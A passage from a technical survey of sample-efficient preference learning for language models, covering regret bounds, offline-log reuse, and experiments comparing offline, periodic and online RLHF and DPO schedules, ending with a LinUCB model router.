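This requires a good sampler. Finding one directly from the reference policy would take exponentially many rounds, but finding a slightly better sampler is easy. Against a weak sampler, the best policy wins nearly every time, and after one interval the trained policy wins nearly as often. A win rate of 73% corresponds to a reward gain of 1. Each interval therefore raises the sampler's reward by at least a constant amount, so about $R_{\max}$ intervals are enough to reach a good sampler.

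The total number of labels needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy is, leaving out logarithms of the other terms,

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. A seventh power is still large. At $R_{\max} = 10$ it is 10 million, compared with 22,000 for $e^{10}$, and it stays above $e^{R_{\max}}$ until the range reaches about 21. Earlier guarantees had larger exponents, though. XPO's regret bound contains $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which corresponds to $e^{4R_{\max}}$ labels, or about $10^{17}$ at the same range. SE-POPO's guarantee also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features (an appendix relaxes this) and that $\beta$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$.

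Chen and colleagues tested a version that leaves out part of the bonus to save computing time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the labeller. The first three columns show win rates on held-out prompts.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | AlpacaEval 2.0 after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 62.4% | 66.6% | 72.4% | 36.1% |
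| XPO | 62.6% | 67.3% | 73.0% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 62.5% | 68.2% | 73.3% | 40.1% |

In the first round, the exploration bonuses made no visible difference. By the third round, SE-POPO led plain iterative DPO by one point on held-out prompts and by four on AlpacaEval. Its answers were also slightly longer, and Chen and colleagues explain that the bonus favours longer answers.

They tested the choice of second response separately, using iterative DPO. After two rounds, a policy that had competed against the reference won about as often as one that had competed against itself (86.8% and 87.0%), but its average reward was lower (−4.09 and −3.35). That fits the theory, since a policy can beat a weak opponent almost every time without being very good. In the third round, the policy that had competed against itself is listed with the lower reward, but the two entries are probably swapped, because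 the main results give the same setup the score listed here for the other policy.

Li and Yan's method also avoids the exponential. Without a KL penalty, its regret bound grows with the reward range only as $R_{\max}^{3/2}$, but it also grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which makes it useless for free text. With a penalty, avoiding the exponential makes the method converge more slowly in $T$, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

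The exponential can also come from an exploration bonus. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the win-rate regret and the periodically updated sampler, and adds a bonus that is larger for pairs unlike those already compared. In theory, the bonus's width is inversely proportional to the sigmoid's smallest slope. The practical version replaces this width with a scale estimated from past comparisons.

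### Two-stage sampling

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* deals with another early cost, the number of reference responses a developer must label before moving to a better policy. Its method collects $m$ ratings on responses from the reference policy, fits a reward and computes an intermediate policy. It then collects $n$ ratings on that policy's responses, refits the reward on all the data and outputs the final policy. Leaving out logarithms and the reward scale, the two stages need

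$$m \approx \frac{D^2}{\beta^2}, \qquad n \approx \frac{1}{\beta\,\varepsilon}$$

where $D^2$ measures how badly the reference policy covers the possible errors in the reward. For three unrelated styles, it is 1 divided by the rarest style's share, which is 100 in the file-recovery example. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first stage therefore takes 10,000 ratings regardless of the target accuracy. The second takes 1,000 ratings to come within $\varepsilon = 0.01$ of the best penalised objective, and 10,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Poor coverage adds a fixed amount to the total. If it multiplied the second stage, as in an alternative version of the theorem, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would take 100,000 ratings.

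The first stage has to estimate every reward to within about $\beta$. Ten thousand reference answers include about 100 in style C, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.09, just inside the required 0.1. Once the errors are that small, the intermediate policy gives every response as often as the final policy does, to within a constant factor, so new data from the intermediate policy covers everything needed for the final policy.

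Live users would lose about 1,790 approvals during the first stage, because the reference policy loses 0.179 per answer. Both stages can run as single batches, which suits human labelling. If the labels are comparisons instead of ratings, both $m$ and $n$ contain a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. At $B = 5$, this factor raises 10,000 labels to about 1.5 million. Two-stage sampling therefore reduces the effect of poor coverage but does not solve the problem of lopsided comparisons.

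### What a log saves

If a developer already has answers from the reference policy to similar prompts, rated by similar users, those answers can count toward the first stage. How much they shorten it depends on which styles are missing from them.

Suppose C's true approval rate is 40% instead of 70%, so that B is the best style and C the worst. A developer who starts without a log and tests each style 200 times loses $200 \times 0.10 = 20$ approvals on A and $200 \times 0.20 = 40$ on C. The log already has 800 ratings of A, 190 of B and 10 of C, so bringing each style to at least 200 takes 10 more trials of B and 190 of C. These trials lose 38 approvals, all on C.

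| True approval rate of C | Lost from a cold start | Lost when topping up the log |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 38 |
| 70% | 60 | 1 |

Using the log avoids 400 of the 600 trials whether C is good or bad. If C is good, it also avoids nearly all of the lost approvals, because the remaining trials give users the best style. If C is bad, it avoids only 22 lost approvals, because the log has too little data on C, the style that loses the most approvals when tested. The developer can't know in advance which case applies. A bandit algorithm would do somewhat better than 200 fixed trials, since it could drop C once C was clearly worse.

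Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, give the corresponding bound for a log that is known to match current users. Leaving out constants,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \;\lesssim\; \sum_{a} \max\left\{\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a} - n_a\,\Delta_a,\; 0\right\}$$

where the sum covers every style except the best, $\Delta_a$ is the loss from giving style $a$ once, and $n_a$ is its number of logged ratings. Each logged rating replaces one online trial and saves what that trial would have lost. With C at 40% and $T = 10{,}000$, the log reduces A's term from 92 to 12 but C's only from 46 to 44. Cheung and Lyu proved that no method can do much better.

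### Demonstrations first, then preferences

The bound above assumes ratings in both phases. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from demonstrations by an expert and continue with online comparisons. Their method, BRIDGE, first trains a policy to imitate the expert. It then draws a boundary around that policy, wide enough to contain the expert's own policy with high probability, and explores only inside it. The boundary's radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of demonstrations $n$. The regret is at most about

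$$\sqrt{T\,\log\!\left(1 + \frac{T}{n}\right)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest thing the expert ever does. For $T = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma_{\min} = 0.01$, this gives 315 with 100 demonstrations, 93 with 10,000 and 11 with a million. The steep savings begin only once there are more demonstrations than online rounds. Regret goes to zero as $n$ grows because the proof assumes that the expert is optimal, but with unlimited demonstrations from an optimal expert, imitation alone would be enough.

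The file-recovery log doesn't meet that assumption, because it comes from a reference policy that answers in style A 80% of the time. If BRIDGE treated those answers as expert demonstrations, it would draw its boundary around that policy. A longer log would tighten the boundary and more firmly exclude a policy that always answers in style C.

In experiments on two small discrete tasks and two simulated control tasks, none involving a language model, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than either imitation or online preference learning alone. Macuglia and colleagues found that a large radius reduced regret only slightly, while one that was too small could exclude the best policy.

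### Preferences first, then ratings

*Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) combines a log of comparisons with online ratings. Its method, warmPref-PS, uses the log to form a probability distribution over possible reward functions. In each round, the method draws one function from this distribution, gives the response that function ranks highest, and updates the distribution with the new rating.

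Two numbers describe the quality of the log. Deliberateness, written $b$ here, is how consistently the rater picks the response they think better, from 0 for random choices upward. Knowledgeability, $\lambda$, is how close the rater's idea of reward is to the truth. For $K$ responses, the average regret over possible environments is at most

$$\sqrt{T f_2\left(\ln f_2 + f_1 \ln\tfrac{K}{f_1}\right)} + 2\sqrt{2\ln K}\,\big(T\tilde f_1 + 1\big)$$

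The proof uses a shortlist of responses that won at least one logged comparison or never appeared in the log. The quantity $\tilde f_1$ is an upper bound on the chance that the shortlist misses the best response, and it falls exponentially as the number of comparisons grows. Adding $1/T$ to $\tilde f_1$ gives $f_1$. The quantity $f_2$ is an upper bound on the shortlist's expected size, and it is smaller when the rater is more deliberate and knowledgeable.

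$\tilde f_1$ includes the term $(1-\mu)^{2N}$, the chance that a response with share $\mu$ is missing from all $N$ logged pairs. For style C, with $\mu = 0.01$ and $T = 10{,}000$, $T$ times this term is 1,340 when $N = 100$ and about 1 when $N = 460$. Identifying the best style from the log alone is far harder. The sufficient condition that Agnihotri and colleagues prove depends on $1/\mu^2$, so it would require more than 200,000 comparisons for a 95% chance of identifying the best style.

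In simulations with ten responses and 100 rounds, five logged comparisons from a mediocre rater reduced regret by 25% to 50%. The theorem doesn't account for this reduction. At the simulations' default deliberateness of $b = 10$, $f_2$ reaches its maximum of $K$, so the guaranteed shortlist is as long as the full list. The guarantee gives a shorter list only when $b$ is above about 25. The evidence that small logs help is therefore empirical, and it comes from synthetic data averaged over five runs.

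### When the log is biased

A log can also mislead, for instance when paid raters produced it but the public will use the model. Cheung and Lyu proved that without some knowledge of how the log differs from users' feedback, no method can both improve on ordinary online learning when the log is accurate and keep online learning's guarantee when the log is biased. This holds even for an infinitely long log.

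Suppose that in a very long log, users approved of style A 50% of the time, B 60% and C 40%. If current users have the same preferences, B is the best style. But current users might instead approve of C 70% of the time. The log is the same in both cases, so the only way to find out which is true is to try C again with current users.

A method that relies on the log rarely tries C. In the first world, it gets 39 more approvals by trying C five times instead of 200. But in the second world, there is a 47% chance that C would get three or fewer approvals in those five trials and look no better than B. A method that then settled on B would lose about 1,000 approvals over 10,000 rounds. Testing C more often would prevent this, but would eliminate the 39-approval gain in the first world.

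The way out is to know a limit $V$ on how far each logged rate can be from the current one. Cheung and Lyu's method, MIN-UCB, computes two upper limits for each style. One uses online ratings only, and the other pools them with the log and adds an allowance for bias. The method uses the lower of the two. For a style with $n_a$ logged ratings, the regret bound then falls by

$$n_a\,\Delta_a\,\max\left\{1 - \frac{\omega_a}{\Delta_a},\, 0\right\}^2, \qquad \omega_a = V_a + \big(\mu_a^{\text{log}} - \mu_a^{\text{now}}\big)$$

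where $\mu_a^{\text{log}}$ and $\mu_a^{\text{now}}$ are the logged and current approval rates. For style A, with 800 logged ratings and a gap of 0.10 to B, the saving is:

| Known limit on the bias | Actual error in the log | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 80 |
| 0.05 | None | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 too low | 80 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 too high | 0 |
| 0.10 | None | 0 |

Even with an accurate log, uncertainty of five percentage points removes three quarters of the saving. The direction of the error also matters, because the learner drops a bad style sooner if its estimate from the log is too low.

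Learning $V$ from live users may lose more approvals than it saves. *Hybrid Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-limit method to choosing sets of options. It explains that a small bias takes many trials to measure, while a large one makes the log useless anyway. In the example, checking A's rate to within 0.05 takes about 400 fresh trials and loses 40 approvals, twice as many as the log would then save. The paper leaves open the case of an unknown bias. Cheung and Lyu mention an existing method, ARROW-CB, that needs no limit on the bias, but its regret bound grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

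A single limit on bias may also be too crude when responses share features. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) measures bias by direction in the space of features, which allows for a log that is reliable about how much detail users want but not about tone. The developer still has to estimate the limits, and Cheung and Lyu cite work that does so by cross-validation. A log from last month's users of the same product would justify a tighter limit than a log from paid raters.

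## Experiments comparing offline, periodic and online training

Researchers have to measure how many labels a large language model needs, because regret bounds can't predict it. In most of their experiments a model acts as the rater, which makes it practical to collect hundreds of thousands of choices and to run several training schedules on the same prompts. Online training usually wins these comparisons, but the size of its advantage and the reason for it are less settled. The reason matters because it determines whether offline training on a better log would bring the same benefit.

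### The first comparisons

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reported that offline training performed comparably to PPO, without careful tuning and with a simpler, more stable training system.

Guo and colleagues challenged that view in early 2024. In their online method, a language model labels the current policy's responses. They tested it with DPO and two similar losses, on summaries and on helpful and harmless dialogue. Human raters preferred the online version of a loss to its offline version about 66% of the time on average. When raters compared summaries from online DPO, the starting model, standard RLHF and RLHF with AI labels, they chose online DPO 58% of the time.

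A choice between two responses doesn't show how much better the chosen one is. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept the AI rater but used its scores instead of its choices, and trained the policy by weighted imitation. They report that the scores agreed with human judgments more often than the choices did, and that the resulting models outperformed those trained with either Guo and colleagues' method or online RLHF.

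### Which explanations survived

Tang and colleagues tried to explain the performance gap between online and offline training. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model to stand in for people and used it to relabel the response pairs in four public datasets. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those pairs. The online method first trained a preference model of the same size on the same pairs, then used it to judge new responses from the policy. Both methods used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference in log-probability between the winning and losing responses toward a fixed target. They differed only in whether the policy was trained on responses from the datasets or on its own.

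Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate, as judged by the golden model, against its KL divergence from the starting model. Under both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the offline results came from several learning rates and penalty strengths and the online results from a single setting. They then tested five explanations for the gap.

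| Possible cause of the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The log covers too few kinds of response | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them, train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The logged responses are poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Barely better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy on logged pairs with its win rate | Little relation |
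| The loss contrasts two responses | Imitate the better response instead | Gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The policy is too small | Use policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed but did not close |

The shuffling test is the most informative because it changes the order of the data but not its coverage. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling lowered performance substantially. Under this loss, a pair seems to help most if it arrives while the policy still gives responses like those in the pair.

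Coverage still explains part of the gap between offline and online training, but how much depends on the loss and the size of the model. With the imitation loss, offline training on the shuffled pairs matched online training. With larger policies, it also came closer to online training on two of three datasets. Chatbot Arena was an exception in several tests, so one dataset's result may not hold for another.

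In the accuracy test, offline policies picked the preferred response in 60% to 70% of logged pairs. Online policies did so in less than 50%, yet they wrote better responses. All the runs also lowered the probability of the logged winning responses, and offline training lowered it the most. This can happen with a contrastive loss because the loss decreases whenever the probability of the losing response falls further than that of the winning one.

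In offline training, the starting policy learned little from responses it would hardly ever give, so a developer may gain little by buying such responses, even excellent ones. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. For the file-recovery assistant, this favours pairing a guided answer with one of the assistant's usual terse answers over pairing two guided answers from a stronger model.

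### Four schedules on the same prompts

Tang and colleagues gave the online method no new labels during training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind supplied new labels during training and counted how many each schedule needed. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. To simulate human raters, they used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This model computed a reward for each response in a pair, and the simulated rater's choice was drawn at random using the Bradley-Terry probability given by those rewards. Prompts came in batches of 64, with one choice per prompt.

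| Schedule | Source of the responses | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | One reward model, then one policy, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous cycle | A new reward model and policy, from the original starting point, every 400 batches |
| Online | The latest policy | A small update to both models after every batch |
| Information-directed exploration | The latest policy, using the most informative pair | As online, plus a model of uncertainty about the reward |

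In every schedule, the policy learns from a reward model's predictions. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ and $y'$, the online schedules move the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\Big(\hat p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability that $y$ wins, and the algorithm computes the KL term token by token. The first term makes $y$ more probable if the reward model expects it to win and less probable if it expects $y$ to lose. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders. If $\hat p$ is 0.55 for a guided answer against a terse one, the guided answer gets a signal of +0.05 and the terse one −0.05, leaving $\epsilon$ aside.

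The second term keeps the policy near an anchor $\bar\pi$, a running average of the policy's recent parameters, whereas the penalty in the standard objective uses a fixed reference policy. Because the anchor moves, the policy can move far from its starting point in small steps, so the bounds on KL-regularised regret don't apply to this algorithm.

A round of online training needs labels for only a quarter of the pairs in its policy update. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, and the rater compares two of them, chosen at random. The policy then trains on that pair and on the pair that the reward model scores highest and lowest, with each pair shown in both orders. It also writes responses to 64 further prompts, which get no labels, and trains on the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring responses to each.

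### The affirmative nudge

Without the constant $\epsilon$, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, the policy improved for a while during online training and then got much worse. Going back to a checkpoint from before this collapse, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave weaker final policies. Adding a small positive $\epsilon$ to every signal prevented the collapse without slowing learning. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the signals in the example above become +0.06 and −0.04, so training pushes toward winners a little harder than it pushes away from losers.

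It isn't obvious why this works, and Asghari and colleagues don't explain it. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the policy is zero, and a constant added to every signal should cancel out on average. It may not cancel here, because the algorithm also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which are not a random sample. A developer should treat the nudge as an empirical fix and test it again on a different model. That will take some trial and error, because the paper deliberately omits details needed to reproduce the results.

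### Choosing the most informative pair

Information-directed exploration replaces the random choice of a pair. It attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, which all take the same internal representation of the prompt and response as input. Each is the sum of a fixed network with random weights and a trained network. The random weights make the networks' outputs differ at first, and training reduces the differences where there is enough data. The 100 networks increase the model's parameters by well under 5%.

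For each prompt, the algorithm considers all 120 pairs among the sixteen responses and has the rater compare the pair with the greatest variance in predicted win probability across the 100 networks. Variance is a better guide than closeness to 50%. Suppose all the networks predict a win probability of 50% for one pair, while for another pair half predict 30% and half predict 70%. Both averages are 50%, but the variances are 0 and 0.04. A label on the first pair would add little information, because the networks already agree that people would split evenly, whereas a label on the second would help show which half is right.

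One example prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

### How large the saving is

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Periodic and ordinary online training also did much better than offline training, though not as well as information-directed exploration. The periodic method retrained once every 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 choices it was still following the same schedule as offline training. Asghari and colleagues say that shorter periods help more but require more computing.

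The tenfold saving was measured, but the same simulator that supplied the choices also scored the final policies. The saving is also relative to offline training, the weakest of the four schedules, so a team that already retrains periodically should expect a smaller saving.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, in which a million choices would do the work of a billion. That number comes from fitting a curve to each schedule's win rate $w$ after $n$ choices:

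$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

Each schedule has its own $a$ and $b$. A larger $b$ makes the shortfall from a 100% win rate shrink faster, so the saving keeps growing with $n$. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold.

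The projection also extends far beyond the data. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so a billion offline choices is 5,000 times as many as the offline schedule could have collected. The formula also assumes that both schedules approach a 100% win rate, which can't be exactly true because the baseline already gives the right one-word answer on some prompts, where a perfect policy can only tie. If 5% of prompts are like that, the win rate can't exceed 97.5%. The experiment supports a growing advantage over the range it measured, but it isn't enough evidence for a developer to plan on a factor of 1,000.

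### Posterior sampling

Liu and colleagues, whose dueling-bandit account of alignment appeared earlier, based their method SEA (Sample-Efficient Alignment) on posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. WarmPref-PS uses it too. For each prompt, SEA draws one reward model at random from an ensemble and picks the response that model scores highest. The chance of trying a response is therefore roughly the share of reward models that score it highest.

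In the file-recovery log, ten ratings of style C leave about a 75% chance that C is better than B, so roughly three quarters of the ensemble should rank C first. But SEA can only choose among responses that the policy proposes. If the policy uses style C 1% of the time and writes 20 candidates per prompt, at least one will be in style C for 18% of prompts. SEA would then choose C in about 14% of rounds, compared with 1% under ordinary sampling.

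How SEA picks the second response depends on who is rating:

- With live users, it draws another ensemble member and takes that member's favourite, so that both responses are likely to be good.
- With paid annotators, it takes the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain, even if the response is probably bad.

The policy trains on the raters' choices and on extra pairs that ensemble members label. Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summaries, with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model as the rater. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as ordinary online training to reach the same win rates. Despite its $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee, the optimistic method XPO finished slightly better than ordinary online training at 1 billion parameters and worse at the larger sizes.

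Liu and colleagues also compared three rules for choosing response pairs, and the ranking depended on what they measured. The live-user rule gave the best responses during training. Choosing purely by uncertainty gave the worst, but improved the final policy faster than the live-user rule did. The annotator rule, which combines a promising first response with an informative second one, improved the final policy fastest. Information-directed exploration resembles the pure uncertainty rule, since it selects pairs for disagreement without considering quality. It therefore suits paid labelling better than live use, and its tenfold reduction in labels doesn't measure how many poor answers live users would see.

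### Deciding which prompts need a label

SEA and information-directed exploration choose which responses to compare. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, also decide whether a prompt needs an outside label at all. Their method writes 20 responses to each prompt, and 20 reward models each vote for a favourite. Vote entropy measures how split the vote is:

$$\mathrm{VE}(x) = -\sum_{j} \hat p_j \log \hat p_j$$

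where $\hat p_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$. A unanimous vote gives 0, and a 10–10 split between two responses gives 0.69. In each batch, the method finds the cut-off that best separates the low scores from the high ones. Prompts above the cut-off go to the rater. For those below it, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. These synthetic labels train the policy but never the ensemble, which would otherwise learn from its own mistakes.

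On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Singhal and colleagues recorded the full cost of each method, added up over three runs of equal length.

| Method | Labels from the rater | GPU-hours | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 192,000 | 67 | 8.8% |
| SEA | 135,900 | 170 | 11.5% |
| AERO | 81,800 | 160 | 11.7% |

AERO used 40% fewer labels than SEA and scored about the same. Compared with online DPO, it used 110,200 fewer labels but 93 more GPU-hours, or about 1,200 fewer labels for each extra GPU-hour. Saving that many labels justifies the extra computing when people supply them, but may not when a reward model does, as one did here.

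Sending the same share of prompts to the rater at random gave lower win rates, so the vote identifies prompts where a label is useful. However, agreement within the ensemble does not prove that a label is right. When Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 synthetic labels against the rater, 76.4% matched.

The evidence that better label efficiency produces better models is mixed. On AlpacaEval, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 15.3% with AERO and 14.2% with SEA. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 44.4% with either method, compared with 40.5% with online DPO and 29.7% before training. But on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the Llama model's style-corrected scores were 17.2% after AERO, 17.7% after online DPO and 17.0% before training, and these differences are within the margin of error. The feedback also came from a reward model whose preference on a given pair never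 changes, and Singhal and colleagues propose testing noisy human feedback next.

Developers can't rank these methods by their headline savings, because each saving has a different baseline.

| Method | What it selects | Saving in labels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed exploration | The pair with the most disagreement | More than 10 times | Offline RLHF |
| SEA | A promising response and an informative rival | 2 to 5 times | Online training without active selection |
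| AERO | The prompts worth labelling, then a pair | 2.3 times | Online DPO over the same number of rounds |

### Is checking easier than generating?

None of this explains why Tang and colleagues found an online advantage without any new labels. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) begin *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* by observing that no such advantage should exist, because a reward model can only lose information about the preferences it learned from, and responses sampled from the policy add no information about people. They proved that RLHF and offline training on the same preferences lead to the same policies if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. The version with a reference policy also requires the policy class to contain the optimum. The result holds regardless of the log's coverage.

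The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* contradict the theorem's prediction. The paper compares offline and online DPO on summarization, with the same loss, settings and human preferences. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst to train on. GPT-4o then compared the resulting summaries with ones written by people.

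| Win rate | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the starting model took as many training steps as one pass of offline DPO, so extra training doesn't explain the gap between their results. Training offline first and then online gave the best result for the smaller model, but not for the larger one.

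Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that checking a response is often easier than writing one. A reward model for the file-recovery question might need to learn only that good answers list the steps and warn against saving new files, while a policy has to produce the correct steps word by word. Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simpler functions, so the same preferences train a better reward model than policy. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy whose responses score highly under the reward model, which rules out policies whose responses no simple reward model would score highly.

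They tested this on two tasks where online training's advantage should disappear. The first was writing two-word summaries, which is hardly harder than checking them. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a round of online DPO raised that only to 23.2%. In the second task, the reward was the word overlap with a hidden reference summary. Checking a summary would require knowing the reference, which would make writing the summary trivial. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO 0.358.

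Both tests fit the hypothesis, but neither rules out other explanations. Two-word answers leave far fewer possible responses for a log to cover, so the gap would also shrink if limited coverage caused it. The overlap test avoids this problem by keeping the summaries long, but its reward model may have been too inaccurate to be useful.

Other experiments lend some support to the idea that checking is the easier task. Tang and colleagues' preference models judged pairs more accurately than policies of the same size, although the preference models had the advantage of reading both responses together. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy directly from choices, without a reward model, and the best version they found was not competitive. If checking is easier, a developer with few labels should use them to train a reward model first.

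### When the models can't represent the answer

A reward model helps only if it can learn something close to the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out which method performs better when one of the models is too limited. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and measure quality by the KL-regularised objective. Their online DPO uses labels that follow people's true preferences, whereas Swamy and colleagues' version uses labels from a reward model.

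| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When only the policy is too limited, RLHF finds the best policy available because it optimises the true reward directly. DPO fits preferences instead, and the policy that fits them best may not have the highest value. Shi and colleagues give a case where online labels don't close this gap, even with a sampling method designed to do so. When only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, while DPO can still find the optimum. When both are too limited in exactly the same way, offline DPO and RLHF again perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both by learning from responses that are relevant to the current policy.

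Shi and colleagues find that reward models have another advantage when data is limited. Suppose each response has $d$ features but only $k$ of them affect the reward. A reward model can use this sparsity to learn from fewer comparisons, but DPO can't, because each token's probability depends on everything that may follow it, which mixes the reward with the reference policy's probabilities. In their two-token example, the squared error in the learned reward after $n$ comparisons is about $k \log d / n$ for a reward model and $d/n$ for DPO.

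The theoretical gain is smaller than it looks. Shi and colleagues cite work in which 4% to 8% of features mattered. If 50 of 1,000 features matter ($k = 50$, $d = 1{,}000$), the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. That rate applies to an estimator that directly limits the number of features, which is hard to compute. The practical alternative has a guarantee of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The proof that DPO can do no better than $d/n$ requires roughly $d^2$ comparisons, or a million here. With that many comparisons, the practical estimator's guarantee is 0.019 and DPO's rate is 0.001, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the estimator that a developer could run.

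Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 safety-related comparisons, and reward models learned the preferences better than DPO did when data was scarce. In other runs, they weakened the reward model by freezing most of its layers, and DPO then outperformed RLHF.

### The case for offline training

The strongest argument for offline training follows from that last result. If a developer has a capable policy but only a small or poorly trained reward model, RLHF may do worse than training directly on the log, because the reward model may score new responses incorrectly. A developer can check for this by testing the reward model on human comparisons of the current policy's responses. Tang and colleagues found that their preference models became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data used to train those models.

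A second argument is that many experiments have compared online training only with DPO and related losses. Hu and colleagues proved in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that these losses have a built-in flaw, so a poor DPO result may be evidence against DPO rather than against learning from a log. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that offline training did about as well as online training on the Chatbot Arena dataset when they replaced the contrastive loss with imitation of the better response. The same change didn't close the gap on the other datasets, so a better loss is worth trying but may not be enough.

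Tang and colleagues also argue that offline algorithms need not perform worse than online ones. An offline algorithm effectively becomes online if the developer keeps updating its log with responses from the latest policy. In their shuffling experiment, pairs that were slightly out of date worked as well as fresh ones. A developer can therefore keep a simple offline loss and still get much of the benefit of online training if the log doesn't fall too far behind the policy.

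## Designing the move from offline training to online updates

The developer has to choose five settings in a hybrid schedule: which part of the system to update, when to start, how much old data to include in each update, how far the log may fall behind the policy, and which policy the KL penalty should measure distance from.

### What to update

The cheapest option leaves every language model frozen and updates only a selector that sends each request to one of them. Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *OrcaRouter*, built such a selector for ten models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. It describes a request by a vector $x$ of 424 numbers, 40 for surface features such as length and the rest from a small text-embedding model. It then picks the model $a$ with the highest score

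$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$$

The first term predicts the reward, which combines answer quality with cost. The second is an optimism bonus. The matrix $A_a$ adds up the requests that model $a$ has already handled, so the bonus is larger for unfamiliar requests. This rule is LinUCB, a standard upper-confidence method for linear rewards.

The offline stage sends each training prompt to all ten models, so each prompt yields ten rewards. Online, the developer sees a reward only for the model that answered, and updates only that model's weights. The table gives scores on RouterArena, a benchmark of 8,400 queries that weighs accuracy against cost.

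| Selector | Score |
|---|---|
| Always the same model (DeepSeek-chat) | 70.3 |
| Cold start, one reward per prompt | 69.8–70.7 |
| Warm start, then one reward per prompt | 72.1 |
| Fitted to all ten rewards on the test queries themselves | 74.1 |
| Best model for every query | 80.7 |

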